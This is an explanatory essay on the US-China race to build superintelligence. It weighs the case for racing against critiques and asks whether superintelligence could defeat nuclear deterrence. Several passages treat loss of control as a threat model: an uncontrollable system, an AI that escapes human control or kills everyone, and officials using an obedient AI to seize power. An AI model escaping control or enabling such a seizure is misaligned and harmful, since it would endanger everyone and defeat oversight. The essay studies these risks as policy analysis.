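# How an international race to build advanced AI could affect war, control of AI and democracy

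## The case for racing and the case against it

The AI race is a competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, to be the first to build artificial intelligence more capable than people. Supporters of racing argue that the winner could dominate every other state, so a country's security depends on winning. Critics argue that racing could start a war between nuclear powers, produce machines that nobody can control, or put so much power in a few hands that democracy would not survive. Analysts disagree about whether China has joined the race at all.

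### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A single system that could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a chemistry experiment, each about as well as a good professional, would be close to AGI. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that ASI might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

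An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens when a system good at AI research designs a better successor, which designs an even better one in less time. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technology would be advancing over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

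The other terms come from military strategy. Nuclear deterrence protects a state by threatening any attacker with unacceptable destruction. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of the United States, which might win an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major American city to do so. Deterrence requires a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and destroy the attacker's cities in return. Missile submarines provide this because an enemy cannot find them all. Strategic stability exists when no nuclear power gains by striking first. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union made it a goal of their arms talks.

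A decisive military advantage is superiority so great that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist or credibly retaliate. For example, a state would have it if it could disable all of an enemy's submarines and missile launchers in one morning. Better tanks and a larger navy would not be enough if the enemy could still destroy the state's cities.

### The racing argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, gave the argument its fullest statement in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that he published in June 2024. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* contains most of the steps:

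1. **Superintelligence may come soon and suddenly.** Aschenbrenner expected AGI around 2027, with an intelligence explosion to follow.
2. **The first state to have it gains a decisive military advantage.** His model is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. ASI could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be worth as much as the coalition's. In a fast intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough.
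3. **The advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons.** Better sensors could locate submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.
4. **China can compete.** It can make adequate chips, it adds electricity supply much faster than the United States, and it could steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories.
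5. **A Chinese victory would be intolerable.** A dictator with ASI could impose his will abroad. At home, robot soldiers and police that never disobey would end the risk of a coup or a revolt.
6. **No treaty would prevent the race.** Aschenbrenner calls the hope for one "fanciful". If a few months' lead decides everything, each side has too much to gain from a secret crash programme.

The United States and its allies, he concludes, must therefore build ASI first.

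He adds that winning by a wide margin is the safest way to win. With a two-month lead, the United States would have to rush through the intelligence explosion whatever the risk, but with a two-year lead it could pause partway through for, say, six months to make sure that it could still trust its systems. Once its victory was clear, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. So Aschenbrenner does want an agreement, but one that the winner dictates. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis. That financial interest is a reason to check his forecasts carefully, but it doesn't affect whether his reasoning is sound.

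Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related plan in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The physicist Max Tegmark quotes its central passage in his rebuttal, *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Under Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, scales up its AI quickly and keeps the same resources from its adversaries. It uses AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offers the benefits of AI to every country that supports it, until even its worst adversaries are better off accepting the bargain than continuing to fight. At best, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union fell and left the democracies without an equal. Amodei seeks a clear advantage, perhaps only a temporary one, rather than the complete dominance Aschenbrenner calls for.

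In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which The Washington Times (2024) describes as a congressionally chartered panel, advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that everyone is heading towards AGI and that it is "critical for the United States to be the first mover". The government would pursue this through contracts with AI companies, and Kuiken compared the effort to the Apollo programme.

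The Commission's AGI is closer to Aschenbrenner's superintelligence than the terms suggest. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the Commission has in mind systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is well beyond the usual meaning of AGI. The Commission's case for racing depends on AI about that capable. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country could profit from ordinary AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or not it had invented it, and its rivals could do the same and keep up, so being first matters most if the race is to superintelligence.

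Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper from Amodei's company, makes a newer and more guarded case. It urges the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls on chips and stopping Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic fears that authoritarian governments would use a lead to automate repression and shift the military balance, and that a close contest would push companies to release models without proper safety checks. But it considers the word "race" misleading because it expects the contest to continue, with no finish line after which somebody has won. This argument could hold even if ASI gave its first owner much less than total dominance, so an objection aimed at total dominance only partly answers it.

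American companies were ahead in 2026. In May, Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and it cited a projection that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Anthropic acknowledges that estimates of the gap between models are uncertain. It competes with the Chinese laboratories and has an interest in the controls it recommends.

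### An objection from the advocates' own premises

Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, published *The Manhattan Trap* in December 2024. They grant that ASI would be as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects and would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also grant that states are rational, understand what ASI would mean, and care above all about their own survival, a view of international politics known as defensive realism. They then ask what would happen to a state that raced under these conditions.

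The first risk of racing is war. If an American ASI could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, a rational Chinese government would see the American project as a threat to its existence and would have a motive to stop it before completion. Katzke and Futerman think cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories would be more tempting than an all-out nuclear attack, because the attacker might hope to keep the war small.

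If the project survives, its builders must control a system that can, by assumption, overpower any army in the world, so losing control would be a catastrophe for them and everyone else. The same assumption makes losing control more likely. If capabilities rose gradually, rivals would keep pace or step in, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. The advantage therefore requires a very fast jump, which leaves little time to find out whether methods that controlled the last system will control the next. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how hard control would be. They claim only that the risk, whatever its size, is greater in the world that the racing argument describes.

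Even if an ASI were perfectly obedient, the agency, company or handful of officials in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as the country would have over its enemies. They might use it well, but democracy would depend on their goodwill. A race makes this worse because the project would have to move quickly and in secret.

A state has to get past all three dangers to gain what it raced for, so AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a short version of the paper, describes them as successive barriers. Moderate risks at each barrier add up quickly. If a state had an 80% chance of passing each barrier, given that it had passed the ones before, its chance of passing all three would be about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These figures are illustrative, and Katzke and Futerman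 give none of their own.

Aschenbrenner knows about most of this. He writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", and he would offer China a deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack on Western projects. He and his critics disagree about whether a wide lead would solve the problem. He thinks it gives the leader time to work on safety and persuades the loser to negotiate. Katzke and Futerman argue that a wide lead would give China the most reason to attack, because China would see that it was about to lose permanently. China might not attack if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and there would be no margin for safety.

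This kind of reasoning is an internal critique, which draws a conclusion from an opponent's premises that the opponent does not want. The usual defence of racing, that ASI would mean total dominance, strengthens the critique because it gives a rival more reason to fight over ASI. But an internal critique cannot show that the premises are true, and Katzke and Futerman say openly that they assume them without arguing for them. If ASI turned out to give its owner only a modest edge, the racing argument would lose its main support. Much of this case against racing would fail too, because few governments would bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres over a modest edge.

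A government that was certain its rival would build ASI regardless might accept all three dangers of racing because it thought coming under the rival's control was worse. The dangers alone are therefore not enough to establish that a state should hold back. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion also requires that each side would rather stop if it could trust the other to stop too.

### An objection that does without those premises

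Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung published their own case against racing in October 2026. They list different dangers from Katzke and Futerman, namely losing the race, war, and loss of control. They include losing because at most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. They mention the threat to democracy, one of Katzke and Futerman's three dangers, only in passing, when they remark that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

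The larger difference is that Rendall and colleagues' argument does not depend on the decisive advantage, which they treat as an open question. They cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against ASI, and they do not try to refute it. In their account, war would result mainly from fear and confusion. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were the stronger. A race would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that feared a disarming strike might be quick to fire even if the fear had no basis. Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a government would attack a rival's project outright, partly because leaders who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

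This kind of argument can appeal to readers who think talk of world domination is overblown. But its proponents have to establish each danger from evidence, whereas Katzke and Futerman could take their biggest assumptions from their opponents. Proponents have to show, for instance, that AI could escape human control and that racing diverts time and money from preventing it. Advocates of racing can contest each point separately.

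Tegmark makes an even stronger claim in *The Hopium Wars*. He considers it highly unlikely that anyone will learn to control AGI before someone builds it, so he calls the contest a "suicide race", which both sides lose as soon as either finishes. Rendall and colleagues argue against racing on the weaker claim that the risk is real and the loss could be permanent. They also doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

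## Whether the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others

Katzke and Futerman take the idea of a decisive military advantage from advocates of racing, but they specify the conditions under which ASI would provide one. The first state's military power would have to grow so quickly that rivals could not keep up by building their own ASI. The ASI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a state with hundreds of warheads could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

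*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of Mexico, and its rivals to the Aztecs. Unlike the Aztecs, who could not strike Spain, a nuclear-armed rival could retaliate against the leading state's homeland. Most of the debate about dominance concerns whether superintelligence could remove that ability to retaliate, and whether the leading state would have time to do this before others caught up.

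### Why nuclear retaliation matters so much

North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The Kim family has kept those weapons despite America's far larger arsenal. James Fearon uses this example in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count, and a confrontation between nuclear states to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares a great deal about the outcome can outbid a strong one that cares less.

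ASI could make a country much richer and its army much better without ending nuclear deterrence. Fearon expects new battlefield technology to help its owner against non-nuclear opponents or in fights over marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but he does not expect it to make invading a nuclear power safe. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, concludes that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world".

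To dominate the others, a state with superintelligence would have to take away their second-strike capability. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe three ways to do that. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons before launch, shoot down the missiles in flight, or disable the networks through which leaders order a launch.

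### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos are fixed, so an attacker knows where to aim. Submarines and road-mobile launchers (the large missile-carrying trucks that Russia and China use) can move, so an attacker would have to find all of them and hit them at almost the same time.

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. But the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might help find them by combining signals that are too faint to be useful separately: sonar, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and the slight wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, develops the idea in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Radar satellites can detect the wakes in certain conditions. If the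 sky is clear, satellites that fire laser pulses could detect even a stationary submarine, down to a depth of about 200 metres. Both methods would give only temporary sightings, so underwater drones would then have to follow the submarines.

Winter-Levy doubts that drones and sensors could find submarines reliably enough. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most drones can't operate for long. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where the enemy could sabotage them. A defender could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single one could lose most of its cities.

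There is a precedent for a temporary advantage. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to Winter-Levy, this advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible.

Mobile launchers look easier for AI to find. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can read, and developers could train a system on the many pictures of Chinese launchers on parade. The system would not need to locate each launcher exactly. In most unclassified models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker uses enough nuclear warheads to cover the whole area where a launcher might be, so shrinking that area reduces the number needed. In a longer version of his argument, *Can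 AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale adds that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison during peacetime, so an attack without warning would catch them there.

The defender has cheap countermeasures. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, make the real ones drive faster, or shoot down satellites in a crisis. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. AI could also help with hiding. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes systems that would splice fake images into an enemy's satellite feed, and underwater drones that would behave like a missile submarine. According to the paper, leads in this contest between hiding and finding are likely to be short and hard to assess while they last.

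### Shooting down the missiles

An attacker with a good missile shield would not have to destroy every enemy weapon, because the shield could stop the few that were left. The shield would have to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads, all in less than 30 minutes.

The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55% chance of success, according to Pimpale. If it fired four at each incoming missile, the chance that all four missed would be about 4% (0.45 to the fourth power). It could engage only eleven missiles before it ran out, and the chance of stopping all eleven would be about 63%, even if the enemy used no decoys. Winter-Levy mentions plans for a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps block North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's.

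Pimpale thinks the obstacle to missile defence is mainly money. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an enemy can always build missiles faster than the defender can afford to stop them. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000 while a rival without the AI still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, enough to make around 100,000 interceptors in space affordable.

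Judging by his own figures, this would be hard. Two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, 21% or 22% on administration, and the remaining 31% to 51% on making and launching rockets. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also need large savings in production. Pimpale gives some reason to expect such savings. For example, a star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But the shield would also have to be cheap compared with a decoy, and Winter-Levy points out that extra decoys often cost much less than extra interceptors.

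### Disabling the command network

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including early-warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think an attacker could not disable some parts of such networks even with AI. Some command bunkers, for example, are easy to find but hard to destroy because they lie 700 metres underground.

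They consider cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and also the hardest to assess. Hackers might blind early-warning systems or delay orders long enough for missiles to arrive. But they would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time beforehand, and discovery could itself start a war. They could test their software only on a model of the target, which would be no better than their knowledge of a very secret system.

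Silencing a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear strike had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the leadership.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon addresses all three routes and applies his argument to everything from today's AI to superintelligence. If an ASI could hack the command network, the network's owner could air-gap it more rigorously, cutting its connections to outside systems. Some orders must still travel by radio, but strong encryption and random codes printed on paper could protect them. If an ASI built a perfect missile shield, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities beforehand, perhaps along drug smuggling routes. If an ASI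 could detect all of those as well, Fearon writes, "That would really be something." He admits he has no answer to an ASI that could brainwash the officers in charge of the weapons, but he doubts nuclear deterrence would then be among anybody's top five problems.

A rival could also hide its weapons in the oceans or in remote orbits. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could follow them.

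Randomisation can keep a state's plans secret even from an ASI. If a general chooses between several plans by tossing a coin in a private room, an ASI cannot predict the choice because it lacks the information it would need. Missiles that change course at random in flight are also unpredictable for this reason.

Fearon's main argument is that no country can rehearse a disarming strike on another's nuclear forces. Such a strike involves thousands of steps, and sensors, missiles, software and people would all have to work on the first attempt. An ASI could run simulations, but these would rest on assumptions about the enemy, and it could not check the results against real attacks. So Fearon cannot see how it could give a leader a reliable estimate of the chance of success. He thinks few leaders would see enough advantage in a first strike to take the risk.

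He acknowledges that some of his countermeasures, such as bombs hidden in foreign cities and missiles that need no further orders after launch, would make the world more dangerous. An air gap also does not guarantee security. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines that had no internet connection. Most of his countermeasures also take time to put in place, and he acknowledges that a one-sided advantage in cyberwar could greatly help conventional forces, at least in the short run.

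### Limits on what a computer could know

Edward Geist draws on computer science to reach a similar conclusion in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). He thinks no amount of sensing and computing power will show a commander everything on the battlefield, although some military planners expect this to happen eventually. Herbert Lin, of Stanford University, explains Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), a review of the book.

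The data a computer receives may be false, because sensors break and enemies plant decoys. The computer therefore needs a theory about which reports to ignore. It cannot get that theory from the reports themselves, because the ones that support it might also be false. Adding sensors does not solve this problem, because their data may be false too.

Geist's other reason is that the calculation could take far too long for a general to use the answer. A set of sensor readings is compatible with many arrangements of the enemy's forces, and the computer has to find the real one. Extra readings rule some arrangements out, but they also make the problem bigger, and in the worst case the amount of computation needed grows faster than any plausible increase in computing power.

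Lin admires the book but notes two gaps in this part of it. The mathematics covers only the worst case, and real battlefields might usually be easier. Computers can also often find an approximate answer much faster than a perfect one. An approximate answer would do for most military purposes, but it is less useful for a disarming strike, where a small error about the submarines could mean losing New York. The defender would also try to make the problem as hard as possible. It can test decoys and jamming against its own forces, which it knows well, while the attacker has to guess how those measures would work.

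Rendall and colleagues question whether people can set such limits. They write that humans speculating about whether an ASI could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla could list everything it knows about fighting and never think of a rifle. Fearon's list of countermeasures likewise covers only the attacks he can imagine.

Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If ASI might do anything that physics allows, there is no defence against it, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to build it would also make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

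The gorilla comparison is strongest against claims about the limits of engineering. People have been wrong before about what machines could do, and a new kind of sensor might find submarines in a way that no physicist has thought of. The comparison is weaker against the coin toss example, because a superintelligence without the missing information could not predict the result any better than a person could. It also does little to support the case for racing, which requires some confidence that ASI would deliver dominance, because it implies that nobody can predict what ASI could do.

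### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A simple calculation shows why the attacker's standard has to be so high. Suppose that the defender has 100 launchers, that the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, and that missing one does not affect the chance of missing another. The chance that none survives is then the chance of destroying one, raised to the power of 100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
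|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | about 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | about 90% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | about 99% |

Even with a 99% success rate against each launcher, which would be extraordinary for any weapon, the attacker would probably fail to destroy them all. To be 99% sure of destroying every launcher, it would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 10,000. The task gets harder as launchers are added. Against 500 of them, a 99.9% success rate gives only about a 61% chance that none survives.

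In a real attack, the outcomes would not be independent, because launchers can depend on the same command network. If the attacker disables that network, none of them can fire, even if they survive. In an extreme case, a single cyberattack has a 99% chance of disabling all 100 launchers and a 1% chance of disabling none. The average number still able to fire is one, as in the top row of the table, but the chance that none can fire is 99% instead of 37%. An attacker would therefore prefer one attack on the command network to 100 separate attacks, which is why states build several networks that work in different ways.

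The attacker can also have a common failure. If all its targeting depends on one satellite system and the defender has a 10% chance of deceiving that system completely, the attacker's chance of destroying every launcher cannot exceed 90%, even with perfect missiles. If the deception worked, all the launchers would survive, whereas independent errors might have left only one or two. An attacker that could not test its plan would struggle to know how many such hidden weaknesses it had.

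A leader would also have to believe what the AI reported. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported, with complete certainty, the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Most presidents would want proof that it was right. A long record of correct predictions by a superintelligence might persuade a reckless president, but success at finding tanks or decoding messages would not prove that it had found every submarine.

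### How long a lead would last

A rival can adopt most of these countermeasures if it has time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons only give a state time to invest in safer ways to retaliate, and that a state without comparable AI will not manage this quickly enough. Lalwani also accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation. A lead would therefore have to last long enough for the leading state to use its AI to build satellites, drones and interceptors.

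The leads that outsiders can measure are short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. He calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, so his figures do not measure only the gap between China and the United States. In cybersecurity, which matters more for an attack on a command network, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

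Aschenbrenner compares such a lead to that of the Gulf War coalition, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. If ASI compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and a seven-month lead nearly six years. Matching the coalition's advantage would require a lead of two to three years. A lead of a few months would be enough only if progress were several times faster still, or if the leader pulled further ahead as its AI improved itself.

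Gaps between public models are weak evidence about the strongest models, which companies may keep to themselves. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and did not launch a model of the same class for general use until June, so a comparison of public models in May would have missed it. A government project to build ASI would probably release nothing. Chinese laboratories could be holding models back too, so the real gap might be larger or smaller than the public one. How well a model does on a benchmark's set tasks may also be a poor guide to whether it could design a better submarine detector.

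Mythos Preview is also the best recent test of how sudden a jump can be. Anthropic restricted it because of what the company called a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding the flaws. So capabilities can jump in a field with military uses, but this jump amounted to months of progress in one part of hacking. Anthropic also gave the model to organisations that would use it to repair their own software, which leaves attackers fewer flaws to exploit.

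A rival could catch up more abruptly by theft than by research. Expensive training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and a spy who copied the file would have the model. Rendall and colleagues mention the view, which two of them had put forward in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The thief would still need enough chips to run the copy, and China has far fewer than the United States. The copy would also soon be out of date if the original were improving itself every week.

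Distillation is a slower way to copy a model, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes unauthorised distillation in *Sharper* (2026) as one way Chinese developers have tried to make up for their shortage of chips. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered it the main reason for China's progress in closing the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so it would do little to help China copy an ASI that the American government kept in a secure building. Today's gap may therefore be short partly because American companies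 sell their models to the public.

The state with the best AI would also not necessarily have the best army. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals could keep up if AI spread gradually, drawing on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2023), an article on electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies. Modern War Institute similarly concludes from Ding's work that technologies such as electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a state's capacity to absorb them often mattered more than whether it had invented them. Fearon applies the point to the military, arguing that an ASI might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, train the units and resolve disputes between the departments involved.

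ASI might speed up much of that work, and robots might do some of it. Still, even in the most detailed case for a disarming strike, preparation would take years. Pimpale expects costs to fall far enough only by the mid-2030s, and the first satellite of the American radar constellation that he hopes could find submarines is due for launch in 2028. Meanwhile, a rival could see the launches and build decoys. Pimpale replies that a large enough AI lead would let the attacker build faster than the defender could respond. His forecast therefore depends on a wide lead that lasts for years, and there is no such lead among the public models of late 2026.

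A lead in AI too short to disarm a nuclear power could still change the balance of power between states. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) offers a framework for how the United States or China could gain or lose power as AGI emerges. According to CNAS, analysts have studied that question less rigorously than whether anyone will achieve AGI.

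## Whether states act to survive, and whether they believe they are in a race

Even if superintelligence could make one state dominant, a government would race to build it only if it wanted to dominate or feared that a rival would, and only if it understood what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival and are well informed about superintelligence. Scholars of international relations have debated the first assumption for decades. The evidence on what governments believe about superintelligence is recent and mixed.

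### Security or power

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states must provide for their own safety because no world government protects them from one another. A state can't pursue any other goal unless it survives. Waltz concluded that states mainly try to keep their position rather than gain as much power as they can, because a state that grows too strong frightens others into arming or allying against it. Katzke and Futerman assume this view, which is called defensive realism.

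States that want only safety can still threaten each other. If one builds missiles for protection, its neighbour sees missiles that could hit its cities and builds its own, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that this security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. ASI could meet both conditions. If it gave a decisive military advantage, it would by definition favour the attacker. Spies might discover that a rival was building it, but not whether the rival wanted it for protection or conquest.

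In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer sets out offensive realism, the theory that a state is safest when it is the strongest, because it can never be sure what others intend or will intend in 20 years. He thought that dominating the world was practically impossible, partly because armies struggle to cross oceans. He allowed one exception, a state with such nuclear superiority that it could destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation. A state whose ASI gave it a decisive military advantage would fit that exception.

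The two theories therefore disagree about what a state would do if it knew its rival had given up on ASI. Defensive realists expect it to stop too, because the threat has gone and building ASI is dangerous. Offensive realists expect it to be tempted to continue, because it could now become permanently safe. Jervis wrote in a 1999 article that the two schools disagree about how much conflict states could avoid. Defensive realists think states could avoid a good deal of it.

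Katzke and Futerman choose the defensive version because advocates of racing say they want to stop an adversary from dominating, not to expand. But one advocate, Amodei, uses the phrase "robust military superiority," which sounds more like Mearsheimer's view that states seek as much power as possible. Even a state like that would have to survive to use its power, so a high enough risk of war or loss of control could deter it too, though it would accept more risk than a state that wanted only security.

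### Whose survival

"Survival" can refer to a country's people, its independence, its system of government or its leader, and some of these can survive when others don't. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the state and its Communist regime disappeared, but its people and its last leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, lived on. The table applies this distinction to three ways a race to ASI could end badly.

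| What has to survive | A rival with ASI takes control but spares the people | Officials at home use ASI to seize power | An uncontrolled ASI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population | Survives | Survives | Dies |
| The state, as an independent country | Ends | Survives | Ends |
| The regime | Probably ends | Ends, if it is a democracy | Ends |
| The leader | Loses power, perhaps life | Depends on who seizes power | Dies |

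In Katzke and Futerman's account, states rank falling under a rival's total control as a worst-case outcome, equal to human extinction. That makes sense if the aim is to preserve an independent state, but someone who cared about the population would rank extinction as far worse. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the first atomic test burning up the atmosphere. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite preference. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

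The choice also affects how a rival would interpret an American offer. The benefits that Amodei would share might suit the Chinese population well, but his phrase "eternal 1991" reminds the Chinese Communist Party of the year its Soviet counterpart lost power. A party that equates the country's survival with its own would see even a generous offer on those terms as a defeat. A dictator who expects prison or death after losing power may take even greater risks, because he personally has little to lose from a disaster that would also kill everyone else.

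### Why states tolerate threats to everyone

In *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that states' record on nuclear weapons either counts against realism or shows an inconsistency in it. He reasoned that a state can't outlive humanity, so a threat to all humanity is also a threat to every state. If states put survival first, as realists claim, they should work hard to remove such threats, yet they have kept thousands of nuclear weapons for decades.

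Complacency could explain part of the record. According to Rendall and colleagues, governments behave as if deterrence will work forever because there has been no nuclear war so far. A government might also see the danger but be unable to remove it alone, since giving up its own weapons would leave other countries' weapons in place.

Katzke and Futerman show that a state could add to the danger while acting rationally. In their example, the United States is about to develop ASI and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A state that wants to survive would therefore build ASI, because building carries half the risk of holding back.

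If the chance that China would build fell below 10%, holding back would be safer. In general, the state builds only if its own chance of catastrophe is lower than the chance that its rival would build.

The result also depends on treating Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China would go ahead and build ASI, and that it would have the same 10% chance of losing control if it did. Holding back would then mean a 2% chance of loss of control (10% of 20%) and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. If loss of control counts as a loss of 1 and Chinese dominance as a loss of *d*, the expected loss is 0.10 from building and 0.02 + 0.18*d* from holding back. The two are equal when *d* is about 0.44, so a government that thought Chinese dominance less than about 44% as bad as extinction should hold back.

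The example also leaves out the other dangers Katzke and Futerman describe. In it, the United States has a 90% chance of keeping control if it builds and an 80% chance of avoiding disaster if it doesn't. If building also carried more than about an 11% chance of a ruinous war or a seizure of power at home, the country's chance of avoiding disaster would fall below 80% (0.9 × 0.89 is about 0.80), and holding back would again be the better choice.

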